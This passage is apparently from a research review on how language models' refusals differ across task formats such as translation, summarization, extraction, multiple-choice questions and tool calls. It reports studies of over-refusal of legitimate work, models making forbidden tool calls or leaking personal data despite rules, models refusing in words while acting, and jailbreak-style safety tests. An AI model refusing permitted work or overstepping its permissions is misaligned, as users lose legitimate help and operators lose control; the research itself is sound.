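GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, refused summaries about twice as often as translations, whereas Llama 2 refused translations more often. Llama 3.3 refused the two at nearly the same rate, and the other three models almost never refused either. Together with Fu and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that there is no single task format that models generally refuse most.

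The output language made a larger difference than the task for Llama 3.3. It refused 1.9% of translations into German, 4.6% into Italian, 5.4% into English and 13.6% into French. It refused 7.2% of summaries, so it would appear to refuse summaries more often than translations if tested only on German, but less often if tested only on French. GPT-OSS refused most often in Italian (9.0%) and least often in English (4.4%). Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute such differences to uneven safety training across languages, which is plausible, but they did not examine the training data.

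Writing the instruction in the language of the source passage instead of the output language also raised the odds of refusal, by a factor of about 1.6 for Llama 3.3 and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. This is the study's most reliable language result, because only the language of the instruction changes while the passage and task stay the same. The two earlier tests gave English instructions with English documents, so if their models behaved similarly, instructions in Chinese would have led to fewer refused translations.

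A refusal rate does not count disclaimers, which are a milder reaction. Gemma 4 refused almost nothing but added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. A translated court ruling should contain only what the original does, so an added warning is a defect there. An ordinary user who pastes in a violent passage might still prefer a short warning to a refusal.

The test has some limits. Wuhrmann and colleagues selected the most severe 100 of 648 candidate passages, so the rates don't describe a court's normal workload. Machine translation produced three of the four versions of each passage, and nobody checked the judges against human labels. The models also responded inconsistently to the same prompt. For Llama 3.3, about 27% of the variation in whether it refused or added a disclaimer came from chance differences between repeated runs. Averaging over thousands of answers can reduce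 the effect of chance, but a single refusal is weak evidence of how a model treats a particular text.

The newest models in the three paired tests are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4, all released before the second half of 2026. None of the tests includes a Claude model. Even successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo moved in different directions, so these results are a poor basis for predicting how the latest models behave.

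### Extraction

None of the three paired tests includes extraction. The studies that cover it test no other task, so they can't show whether a model refuses extraction more or less often than summarization of the same text.

The most relevant figures come from a study of gun violence, *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used two small Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violent injuries. The interviews averaged about 11,500 words, and in most runs the researchers split them into pieces of at most 256 tokens. The models refused an average of 44% of requests across the experiments, mostly on the grounds that the content was too graphic.

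This is over-refusal, and each refusal removes part of a survivor's own account from the analysis. Splitting the interviews may have made refusals more likely, because a short excerpt about a shooting gives little sign that it comes from a research interview, though some of the prompts did explain the context. Listing themes is only loosely a form of extraction, because the model has to name the themes itself.

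Researchers who extracted facts from criminal judgments had almost no such trouble. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes a system that finds the passage in which a court sets out what the defendant did. A language model found it in 98.75% of verdicts, and hand-written search patterns found it in 97%. The model found no passage in 12% of 200 difficult cases, but in nearly all of these it had correctly followed strict instructions to report no match. Refusal can therefore have caused very few of the failures, even though criminal verdicts routinely describe violence.

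These two studies differ in model, language, instructions and subject matter, so we can't tell which difference led to the refusals. Copying out a passage may be less likely to provoke a refusal than interpreting one, but that is a guess. *QExplorer* (2025), which extracts search keywords from reported posts to help moderators find similar ones, notes that publicly available models tend to refuse offensive, sexual, violent or fraudulent material.

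The nearest substitutes for extraction in a paired test are Fu and colleagues' classification tasks and document questions. A model wrote each question from the document itself, so answering it usually means finding a detail in the text, much as fact extraction does. Llama 2 7B summarized 26.0% of the documents, answered 12.8% of the questions about them, and classified 18.9% of them by sentiment and 12.7% by topic. The 13B model processed document questions less often than either classification task. If extraction resembles document questions, Llama 2 would refuse it more often than summarization.

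Llama 2's refusals also matched the harm in the output poorly on classification. The 7B model refused to label the sentiment of 81% of the documents, although a sentiment label would have contained nothing dangerous.

Results on classification predict results on extraction less well when the text contains dangerous instructions. Unlike a one-word label, a list of the materials and quantities in a weapon recipe can be harmful in itself. The list omits most of the recipe's words but keeps much of what makes it dangerous, and a classifier may detect it less reliably than the original prose. A proper test would use the same harmful documents for extraction, summarization and translation, and count refusals separately from harmful output. *Multitask Mayhem* (2024) compares summarization, translation, classification and code generation, but it mainly studies how fine-tuning on those tasks affects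 safety.

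## Training experiments: refusal taught on one text task and tested on others

Unlike a test of released models, a fine-tuning experiment lets researchers choose the refusals themselves and then test formats that those refusals never covered.

### Refusals for one task, tests on four others

In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They collected 2,000 harmful documents, averaging about 700 tokens, and had a Llama 2 model write a refusal for each. Each training example combined a task instruction, a harmful document and its refusal. The five tasks were summarizing, translating into Chinese, labelling sentiment, restoring capital letters and predicting the next sentence. In the main experiment, they trained each model on refusals for only one task.

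A model trained on nothing but refusals would probably refuse everything, so the researchers mixed in 20,000 harmless instructions and answers from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Training then minimizes

L = −Σ log p(y⁺ | x⁺) − Σ log p(y⁻ | a, x⁻)

The first sum covers the harmless examples, where x⁺ is an instruction and y⁺ is a good answer. The second covers the refusals, where a is the task instruction, x⁻ is the harmful document and y⁻ is the refusal. The number of refusals ranged from 10 to 2,000, or 0.05% to 9.1% of all examples. Fine-tuning used LoRA adapters of rank 8.

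The researchers then tested each model on 100 harmful documents in each of the four other formats, with instructions worded differently from those in training. The table gives the average share of documents that Llama 2 7B processed in those four formats:

| Task with refusals in training | 10 refusals | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 93.5% | 55.3% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 46.3% |
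| Sentiment | 94.3% | 73.3% | 54.8% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Translation | 93.0% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 51.0% | 64.3% |
| Case conversion | 93.8% | 70.8% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Next sentence | 97.3% | 59.3% | 62.3% | 55.5% | 59.0% |

Training the model to refuse harmful documents on any one transformation task reduced harmful compliance on the others but did not eliminate it. In the best case, after training on 500 summarization refusals, the model still processed 38.0% of the harmful documents on tasks it hadn't been taught to refuse.

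Increasing the number of summarization refusals from 500 to 2,000 brought no further gain. Results appeared to worsen, from 38.0% to 46.3%, but this is less certain because each average comes from 400 answers about the same 100 documents, which gives a standard error of 2.4 to 4.9 points. A second training run might also have given a different result.

Fu and colleagues conclude that training on refusals for summarization, the weakest format in the earlier test of Llama 2, protects the other formats best. That holds for Llama 2 with 100 or more refusals, but not consistently for Llama 1, the older model they also trained. With 500 refusals, summarization was the worst of the five choices for Llama 1 (57.5%, against 34.5% for next-sentence prediction), and it became the best only with 2,000. The comparison is also slightly unfair because each row averages a different set of four tasks, and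 a model trained on summaries isn't tested on harmful summaries. The averages also don't show how well refusal carried over from summaries to translations.

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from a second experiment, which split the same number of refusals equally among the five tasks. Case conversion was the hardest task to teach directly:

- With 100 case-conversion refusals, Llama 2 processed 90% of harmful documents in that format.
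- With 400 more refusals for case conversion, it processed 75%.
- With 400 more refusals for the other four tasks instead, it processed 30%.

Refusals in other formats helped case conversion much more than extra refusals in its own format. One plausible reason is that a model trained on refusals with only one instruction can associate them with that instruction, while training with five encourages it to rely more on the document. All the mixtures drew on the same pool of documents, so different content can't explain the result.

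It is less clear whether the experiment taught Llama 2 to refuse or restored refusals it had already learned. The chat version of Llama 2 7B processed 26.0% of harmful summaries in the earlier test, but in this one the model processed over 90% of harmful documents after training with 10 refusals. Either the researchers started from the pre-trained version, or they started from the chat version and the 20,000 harmless examples removed most of its refusals. The paper doesn't specify which. Llama 1 gives clearer evidence because Meta never released a chat version of it.

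### How much of the drop is over-refusal

The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, which consists of general instructions, so few if any of them paired the same task prompt with a long, harmless document. A model could therefore fit the training data by refusing every long document, and this would look like excellent transfer in the test on harmful documents.

Fu and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 100 ordinary news articles and 100 harmless documents from BeaverTails, which also supplied some of the harmful training documents. The table shows the results for models trained on summarization refusals. These models were tested on harmful documents in the four other formats and were asked to summarize the harmless ones.

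| Refusals | Llama 2: harmful | Llama 2: harmless, similar source | Llama 2: news | Llama 1: harmful | Llama 1: harmless, similar source | Llama 1: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.5% | 95% | 97% | 98.2% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 55.3% | 96% | 97% | 86.8% | 94% | 99% |
| 500 | 38.0% | 93% | 97% | 57.5% | 92% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 47.0% | 95% | 98% | 46.5% | 79% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 46.3% | 96% | 98% | 22.0% | 62% | 28% |

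Over-refusal accounts for much of Llama 1's improvement. Its best result on harmful documents, 22.0%, came from a model that refused to summarize 72% of news articles. According to the paper's text, Llama 1 rejected about 80% of news articles with 500 refusals, but the paper's table gives 18% with 500 and 78% with 1,000. Either way, many of the refusals were unrelated to harm. The model refused news articles more often than harmless BeaverTails documents, probably because the news articles were less like anything it had seen answered.

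In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal training makes a model refuse in response to whatever cues accompany the refusals, including harmless ones. That explanation fits this experiment, where the harmless cues would include the summarization prompt and the length of the document.

Llama 2 refused more selectively. After training on 500 refusals, it still summarized 93% of the harmless BeaverTails documents and 97% of the news articles, almost the same as after training on 10. The BeaverTails documents are the harder test because they resemble some of the harmful ones in origin and style. Unless the model treated harmless text very differently in the other formats, most of its 55-point drop in compliance on harmful text was a response to the harmful content.

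That condition matters because the tabulated results for harmless documents cover only summaries. A model trained to refuse to summarize harmful documents might still summarize news normally but refuse to translate it. Spreading 500 refusals over five tasks also reduced the share of similar harmless documents that Llama 2 summarized, from 93% to 87%, though the share for news stayed at 96%. The same change affected Llama 1 much more, and it summarized only 29% of the news articles.

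Researchers also disagree about which refusals to count as mistakes. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which studies translation, sentiment analysis and rephrasing among other tasks, counts any refusal of a harmless task as over-refusal, no matter how harmful the text is. By that definition, the 500 refusals in *Cross-Task Defense* trained the model to over-refuse. OpenAI's rule for supplied text would also permit many of these translations and summaries. The experiment is still informative about how refusal spreads, but a developer who follows such a rule would not want some of the refusals it produced.

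### From questions to instructions

Most refusal training uses only refused questions, but none of the models in *Cross-Task Defense* were trained that way. The closest early experiment covers a much smaller change of format. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 harmful questions, had GPT-3.5 write safe answers that were mostly refusals, and reworded each question as an instruction. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide to doing so.

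Researchers fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus safety examples phrased as questions, instructions or an equal mixture of the two. Training on questions made the model safer, but it complied with harmful instructions more often than a model trained on refused instructions. The mixture did about as well as instructions alone, though it contained half as many instructions.

A question about burglary and a request for a burglary guide have the same topic, and both require the model to supply the content. If refusal carries over imperfectly between them, there is little reason to expect it to carry over fully to a request to translate a burglary guide. But the evidence for imperfect carryover is limited. Bianchi and colleagues report this comparison only as average scores on a chart, and the scores are a model's ratings of how harmful the answers are, not a count of refusals.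 They also caution that their test instructions vary little in phrasing.

The safety data also caused over-refusal. After training on 2,000 safety instructions, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

### Harmless fine-tuning on four kinds of task

In *Multitask-Bench*, the published version of *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments to test whether models that refuse harmful open requests also refuse to translate or classify harmful text. They took models that already refused and fine-tuned each on 1,000 harmless examples of one task: summarizing scientific papers, writing code, translating French into English, or classifying the sentiment of stock-market news.

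The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers tested each model on 205 harmful prompts: 50 requests to write text, 51 requests for code, 49 translations and 55 classification questions. GPT-4o classified each response as an answer or a refusal, and its labels agreed well with the majority vote of three people (kappa of 0.83 to 0.84).

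All three original models refused every harmful request to write text, and even after harmless fine-tuning none answered more than 4% of them. The other formats varied widely:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Harmful code | Harmful translation | Harmful classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Nothing | 12% | 91.8% | 51.8% |
| | Summaries | 14% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| | Code | 48% | 95.9% | 60.7% |
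| | Translation | 6% | 91.8% | 91.1% |
| | Classification | 6% | 89.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nothing | 8% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| | Summaries | 8% | 6.1% | 30.4% |
| | Code | 16% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| | Translation | 0% | 8.2% | 42.9% |
| | Classification | 4% | 6.1% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 39.2% | 29.4% | 80.4% |
| | Summaries | 33.3% | 43.1% | 69.1% |
| | Code | 90.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
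| | Translation | 25.5% | 98% | 91% |
| | Classification | 37.3% | 68.6% | 87.3% |

A developer who checked only requests to write text would have missed almost all of this damage. Training on code was the most harmful overall, raising the average across the four test formats from 37% to 71% for Llama 3.1, from 39% to 51% for GPT-4o-mini and from 11% to 18% for Gemini. Training on summaries changed each model's average by no more than one percentage point, although the rates for individual formats changed.

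Jan and colleagues say that fine-tuning on any task generally makes models more willing to translate harmful text. This is true of Llama 3.1, but GPT-4o-mini was already translating nearly everything, and Gemini's rate never rose above its original level. Results also varied among three smaller open models. Phi-3-mini translated every harmful passage after any of the four kinds of training, up from 61.2%. Gemma 1.1 7B's translation rate rose from 24.4% to 100% after translation training, while its rate on classification fell from 61.8% to 34.5%. The translation rate of the chat version of Llama 2 rose only from 18.4% to 32.6% after translation training, but reached 100% after code training.

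### Text-only refusals against refusals in four formats

The next experiment comes closest to testing whether refusal of ordinary requests transfers to translation. Jan and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and added 200 safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* to the 1,000 harmless ones. The safety examples are all open requests for text, with no translations or classification questions. In another version, they added the same proportion of examples from a new dataset of 2,020 harmful prompts covering all four formats.

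These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Fine-tuned on | Translation: no safety data | Text-only | Four formats | Classification: no safety data | Text-only | Four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 43.1% | 2% | 0% | 69.1% | 9.1% | 2% |
| Code | 100% | 74% | 0% | 90.9% | 67.3% | 18% |
| Translation | 98% | 98% | 35% | 91% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Classification | 68.6% | 36% | 0% | 87.3% | 41.8% | 16.4% |

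In the model tuned on summaries, 200 text-only refusals cut compliance with harmful translation requests to 2%. That is well below the original Llama 3.1's 29.4%, so the refusals did more than undo the increase caused by fine-tuning. In the model tuned on translation, the same refusals had no measurable effect on harmful translation, though they cut compliance with harmful code requests from 25.5% to 2% and with harmful classification requests from 91% to 52.7%.

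The most likely explanation is the case described in the theory section, in which training on a harmless task works against refusal in a format that the safety data leaves out, though the researchers didn't measure gradients. The model had trained on a thousand completed French-to-English translations, and the harmful test prompts also asked for French-to-English translation. When the harmless data contained only summaries, training on it worked against refusal less strongly, so refusal could carry over to other tasks.

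The four-format data supplied the missing examples and reduced the translation-tuned model's rate of harmful translation to 35%. That is a large improvement, but it was still the only one of the four Llama models that translated any harmful passages. If the 200 safety examples were spread evenly over the formats, the model saw only about 50 refused translations alongside 1,000 completed ones, and a higher share of refusals might have worked better. Combining text-only refusals with Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier that checks prompts and answers, had a similar effect, reducing the rate to 32%.

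The split is much less visible in the two commercial models. After translation training with text-only refusals, GPT-4o-mini translated 57.1% of harmful passages, within the range of 44.9% to 61.2% for the other three kinds of training. All four figures are far below the original model's 91.8%, so some refusal carried over from text to translation, but the model still translated about half the passages. With four-format data, the range fell to between 4.1% and 8.2%. Gemini's rate of harmful translation after translation training rose from 8.2% to 18.4% with text-only refusals, a difference of about five passages, and fell to 0% with four-format data.

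Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, found independently that the format of safety data matters. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on well-defined tasks such as multiple-choice questions, including versions rewritten with prompts meant to make the model obey any request. A second model reworded the safety examples to match the format and style of the harmless task data. When these matched examples made up only 1% of the mixture, harmful compliance was below 5% in most conditions. In the worst condition, harmful compliance stayed at 40% or higher even when ordinary safety examples made up half the mixture. Matched examples tended to cause more over-refusal than ordinary ones. Eiras and colleagues tested the models on open harmful requests, so their results don't show that the method makes models refuse to summarize or translate harmful documents.

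The four-format safety data in *Multitask-Bench* contains refusals in every format tested, so its advantage isn't evidence of transfer. The gain on translation, for example, may come entirely from the refused translations. Measuring transfer would require leaving one format out of the safety data and testing on it. The two safety datasets also differ in source and harmful content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. The five-way mixture in *Cross-Task Defense* is better evidence that variety itself helps, because the pool of documents and the number of refusals stayed constant.

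### Over-refusal in Multitask-Bench

Jan and colleagues report that four-format data hardly reduced helpfulness, but most of their checks used harmless prompts only from the task the model had been trained on. The summary-tuned Llama 3.1, for example, answered 100% of harmless summary requests, but that score would be the same if it had refused every harmless translation. They report no helpfulness results for text-only refusals. Over-refusal could therefore account for much of the drop in harmful translation from 43.1% to 2%, but the published results are not enough to determine how much.

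Even on the narrow check, four-format data made Gemini answer fewer harmless prompts. The share it answered fell from 94.6% to 82.7% after summary training and from 95.2% to 82.8% after translation training. GPT-4o-mini's share fell by at most four percentage points.

A broader test used a Llama 3.1 model tuned on all four tasks at once with 5% four-format data. The model complied with 8% of harmful translation requests and 25.5% of harmful classification questions. It answered only 78% of harmless translation requests from the original source, 93% from a second source, and 82% of harmless multiple-choice questions, compared with 99% or 100% of harmless text and code prompts. The paper describes the false refusals as low, but failing to answer 22% of ordinary translation requests would make a model a poor translator. The false refusals were concentrated in translation and classification,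 the two formats in which Llama 3.1 answered the most harmful prompts after each kind of harmless fine-tuning.

### Weaknesses in the design

The test doesn't use the same harmful requests for each task. The text prompts ask for things like propaganda for drug use, the code prompts ask for malware, and a typical translation prompt is an abusive tweet. Translating an insult the user already has is much less serious than writing ransomware, and OpenAI's published rules would generally allow it. GPT-4o-mini's original rates of 0% on text and 91.8% on translation are therefore weak evidence that refusal failed to carry over. The study's useful comparisons are those within one format before and after training, because the prompts stay the same.

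The name "classification" is also misleading, because the published examples are forced choices. One asks for the best way to forge documents and offers two options, and another asks whether men or women are "too sensitive". Picking an answer endorses a stereotype or gives a small amount of advice, whereas labelling a post as hateful for a moderator does neither. High rates on these questions therefore don't show that models are unsafe when they do moderation work. The harmless training data doesn't match these questions either, since it consists of sentiment labels for financial news. Training and test data matched much more closely for translation, which could be one reason why the split result appeared there.

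The tests include no harmful summarization tasks. Summaries appear only in the harmless training data, where the paper groups them under text generation, so we can't infer from the 0% for text generation whether a model would summarize a weapons manual.

With about 50 prompts per format, each prompt changes the rate by about two percentage points, and a rate of 35% has a standard error of nearly 7 points. The differences between 43.1% and 2% and between 98% and 35% are far too large to be sampling error, but many of Gemini's changes could be. Some of the Llama figures for translation, including 29.4% and 43.1%, are possible with 51 prompts but not with 49, so the number of prompts seems to have varied slightly.

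Results can also vary between training runs. In three trials of one GPT-4o-mini setup, the overall harmful compliance rate was fairly stable, at 18.5%, 17.1% and 14.6%, but there were no repeat trials for the Llama model with the split result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprisingly large variation in safety results after trivial changes to a fine-tuning setup. The split result would need to be repeated with several random seeds before it could be treated as a general rule. Differences between the models are harder still to interpret, because Llama was trained on its data once in batches of 2, and the commercial models were trained on theirs five times in batches of 16.

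The labels for the amount of safety data are also inconsistent. The caption to the text-only results mentions 5% for one condition, but every row is labelled 20%. The higher figure is probably right, since the researchers describe using 200 safety examples with 1,000 harmless ones. That is 20% of the number of harmless examples, or one-sixth of the whole mixture.

### The experiment nobody seems to have published

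No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a model to refuse using only harmful questions and then test whether it also refuses to summarize, translate or extract information from the same harmful material. The text-only condition in *Multitask-Bench* is close, but its models had already received refusal training from their developers, which may have included other formats.

Recent training experiments have examined transfer between topics. *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3-8B to refuse certain requests for political persuasion, and the model also began refusing other kinds of harmful requests, along with some harmless ones. The false-refusal rate near the political boundary rose as high as 49% when the training data lacked pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, compared with 3% to 8% when it included them. A comparable remedy for formats would pair each refused document with a similar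 harmless one under the same task prompt. The *Cross-Task Defense* mixture had no such pairs.

The missing experiment would start from a pre-trained model that has never learned to refuse. Researchers would train one copy on refused questions and another on the same number of refusals spread over questions and summaries on the same subjects. Neither training set would include translation or extraction. The researchers would then test both copies on harmful and harmless documents in every task format, report results for each format separately, and repeat the training with several seeds. The documents from *Cross-Task Defense* and the questions from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* would supply much of the material, and both projects trained 7-billion-parameter models with small LoRA adapters, so the cost would be modest.

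## Multiple-choice questions and tool calls as test formats

Refusal also varies with format outside transformation tasks. Some models that refuse a harmful open-ended question will pick the harmful answer from a list, and some that follow a rule in text will break it when given tools. A multiple-choice answer only selects text already on the page, but a tool call is an output that a surrounding program carries out, so it can move money or open a medical record.

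### Choosing between a safe and a harmful answer

*Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 chat models on the same questions in two forms. The questions covered five topics, including privacy and fairness, and the published percentages imply 15 questions per topic. In the open-ended form, GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. In the multiple-choice form, the model had to choose the better of two answers, a safe one, typically a refusal, and a harmful one. The researchers repeated each question with the options in a different order, and a model passed only if it chose the safe answer every time.

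On average, the models answered 95% of the open-ended questions safely but passed only 51% of the multiple-choice ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on both (100% and 96%), while Baichuan2-7B, a small Chinese model, scored 97% on the open-ended questions and 20% on the multiple-choice ones. Wang and colleagues call this gap "fake alignment". They think safety training taught these models what a safe answer sounds like but not what makes it safe.

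To test transfer, they also fine-tuned two of the weakest models, ChatGLM2 and MOSS, on the open questions, using the text of the safe options as the answers. Both models then answered every open question safely, but memorizing these answers barely helped them pick out the same answers in the multiple-choice versions. There, ChatGLM2 rose from 17% to 29%, a gain of nine questions, and MOSS fell from 11% to 7%, a loss of three.

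Training on multiple-choice questions worked much better. Wang and colleagues built them from a separate set of more than 900 harmful questions and fine-tuned five models on them. Almost all of the models then handled about 80% or more of the test questions safely, in both multiple-choice and open form. The improvement comes mostly from training directly on the multiple-choice format. Scores on open questions had little room to rise, so the experiment can't show much about transfer from multiple-choice to open questions.

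Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, ran a larger comparison with 1,442 harmful requests and 13 models. Each model had to answer the requests, choose between a harmful answer and a refusal, and judge whether a given answer was safe. These are the failure rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Answering | Choosing | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
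| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 20.5% | 10.6% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.4% | 9.4% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7% | 15.4% | 40.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.4% | 31.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 56.2% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 66.1% | 43.0% |

All 13 models failed more often at choosing and judging than at answering. But the failure rates are not directly comparable, because a model that refuses everything would have a 0% failure rate on answering, while random guessing would give a 50% failure rate on choosing and judging. ChatGLM3 was the fourth-best model at choosing but no better than chance at judging, which is odd if both tasks measure the same understanding of what is harmful.

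### Safety or test-taking skill?

To check whether small models are just bad at multiple-choice tests, Wang and colleagues gave the same 14 models 100 science questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The average multiple-choice score was only about 5 points lower. They concluded that the models could handle the format and that the much larger gap on safety questions must come from safety training.

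The scores of the individual models, however, suggest that the multiple-choice safety score partly reflects skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Across the 14 models, accuracy on multiple-choice science questions has a correlation of 0.92 with the multiple-choice safety score, compared with only 0.64 for accuracy on open science questions. The models that did badly on the multiple-choice safety questions were largely the ones that did badly on the multiple-choice science questions. Fourteen models is a small sample, and several belong to the same families, but the difference between the two correlations is hard to explain if test-taking skill played no part.

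The scoring probably made this worse. Wang and colleagues describe the rule about reordered options only for the safety questions. With two options in two orders, a model that guesses at random passes 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first option never passes. MOSS, ChatGLM2 and Baichuan2-7B all scored below 25%, probably because they favoured one position. That would also weaken the fine-tuning result, because MOSS could have learned to prefer safe answers and still failed by favouring one position.

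Some failures in *SG-Bench* are refusals to answer the question. For Llama 2 13B, these made up 13.9 of the 31.6 points in the "choosing" column. They are over-refusals, since the model only had to say which answer was better. For Llama 2 7B, refusals made up only 3.6 of the 56.2 points, and the rest were wrong choices. The instructions told the models to put harmlessness first, so a misunderstanding of "better" can't explain the wrong choices.

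Three worked examples in the prompt cut Llama 3 8B's failure rate at choosing safe answers from 66.1% to 23.4%, so the model could evidently recognise many more safe answers than it chose without them. But the same kind of examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate from 6.5% to 24.7%, and only 8 of the 13 models improved. Because the score changes this much with the layout of the prompt, it is a poor measure of anything as stable as a model's values.

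I would therefore read a wrong choice as evidence that the model judges answers poorly, which matters if a developer uses it to moderate posts or select among drafts. A wrong choice is weak evidence that the model would write the harmful answer itself.

### When the options are dangerous facts

Other multiple-choice tests offer no safe option. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and each correct answer is a fact. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared these questions with open versions without options. They sampled ten answers to each open question from Llama 3.1 8B and eight from Qwen3-8B.

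The models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even those that Llama had refused in most of its open answers. Llama chose the correct option about as often on the questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused, so its refusals were not linked to a lack of knowledge. Qwen3-8B refused far fewer open questions, so its results provide less evidence about the gap between the two formats.

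The measurement exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers identified refusals in open answers of up to 256 tokens by matching phrases. For multiple-choice questions, they checked only the most probable next token and counted a refusal if it was not one of the four letters. Still, the letter was often correct, so the model gave answers in multiple-choice form that it withheld in open answers. A developer can use a WMDP score to estimate what a model knows, but not whether the model would tell a user.

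Newer models show smaller gaps, at least on milder subjects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models from early 2026 the same test items with and without answer options. Without options, the measured safety score rose by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. On a general knowledge test, scores were instead 9.2 points higher with options, which counts against the idea that multiple choice is just harder.

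But Gringras attributes the gaps to measurement. A program read the chosen letters, while a model judge graded the open answers, so a lenient judge could have produced the difference. None of these tests involves refusing a harmful request, so their gaps are only loosely comparable to the 44-point gap in *Fake Alignment*.

### The same request with and without tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* by Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) is the closest thing to a paired test for tool calls. They simulated a bank whose rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a payment to get around that limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received the same prompts and rules in three settings: without tools, with tools that allowed violations, and with tools that blocked them. The study's "1,500 scenarios" are 250 prompts, each run in three settings on two models.

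| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The percentages are violation rates. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but the results section lists the violations by Mistral shown here. Mistral's violation rate on emergency requests was the same with and without tools.

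The change is large for Llama, but the two conditions measure different things. A violation means unsafe advice when the model has no tools, and an attempted or completed transfer when it does. A model without tools can truthfully say that it cannot make the transfer. The rule is also a company's spending limit, which a model could break by overlooking it or getting the arithmetic wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that a text-only test can miss rule violations, but only indirect evidence about refusal of harmful requests.

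Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic cases and completed them in 41%, and they attribute the difference to blocking. The simulated bank blocked violations in half of the runs with tools, and 41% is exactly half of 82%, so the difference may only reflect how the researchers divided the runs.

### Refusing in words while acting

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial-scale models as assistants in areas such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Each model had simulated tools with access to sensitive data, and the requests were for data that the rules put off limits. Five of the seven requests in each area used known methods of getting round safety training. The researchers recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden call and whether it refused in its final message. The 17,420 usable runs included harmless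 controls.

The next table gives the share of runs with each outcome. The first, third and fourth columns come from runs with an ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. For the second column, the system prompt also included instructions to check authorization and protect personal data.

| Model | No forbidden call | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Forbidden call, but text refuses | Forbidden call, personal data in text |
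|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 57% |

In most of the failures, both the text and the tool calls were unsafe, so they don't fit the paper's title, which says that text safety does not transfer to tool calls. GLM-4.7 made forbidden calls in 77% of runs and then repeated personal data to the user in 57%, while it refused in words in only 7%. GPT-5.2 is the exception, since it refused in words while making a forbidden call in about one run in five.

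Even the contradictory cases are ambiguous. The scored message comes after all the tool calls, so a model might have opened a file, seen what it contained and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the query itself is the violation, which is reasonable for medical records. But a model that reads a file and then declines to share it has not ignored its own refusal. The study also didn't test the models without tools, so it can't show whether they would have refused the same requests in an ordinary chat.

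Claude's lead also needs careful interpretation. It made no tool call in 74% of runs, and in runs with tool calls, each of the six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. The researchers conclude that Claude was mainly avoiding tools, not following the policy better. I find this unconvincing because making no call is the right response when a user asks for forbidden data, and restricting the comparison to runs with calls excludes most of the successful refusals. Claude's rate of tool use on permitted requests would help distinguish good judgement from a general reluctance to use tools.

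On those permitted requests, the scoring wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs overall but 14.2% of DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's figures are the least reliable. An external block on forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 points but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls.

### Safety training in chat, tests with tools

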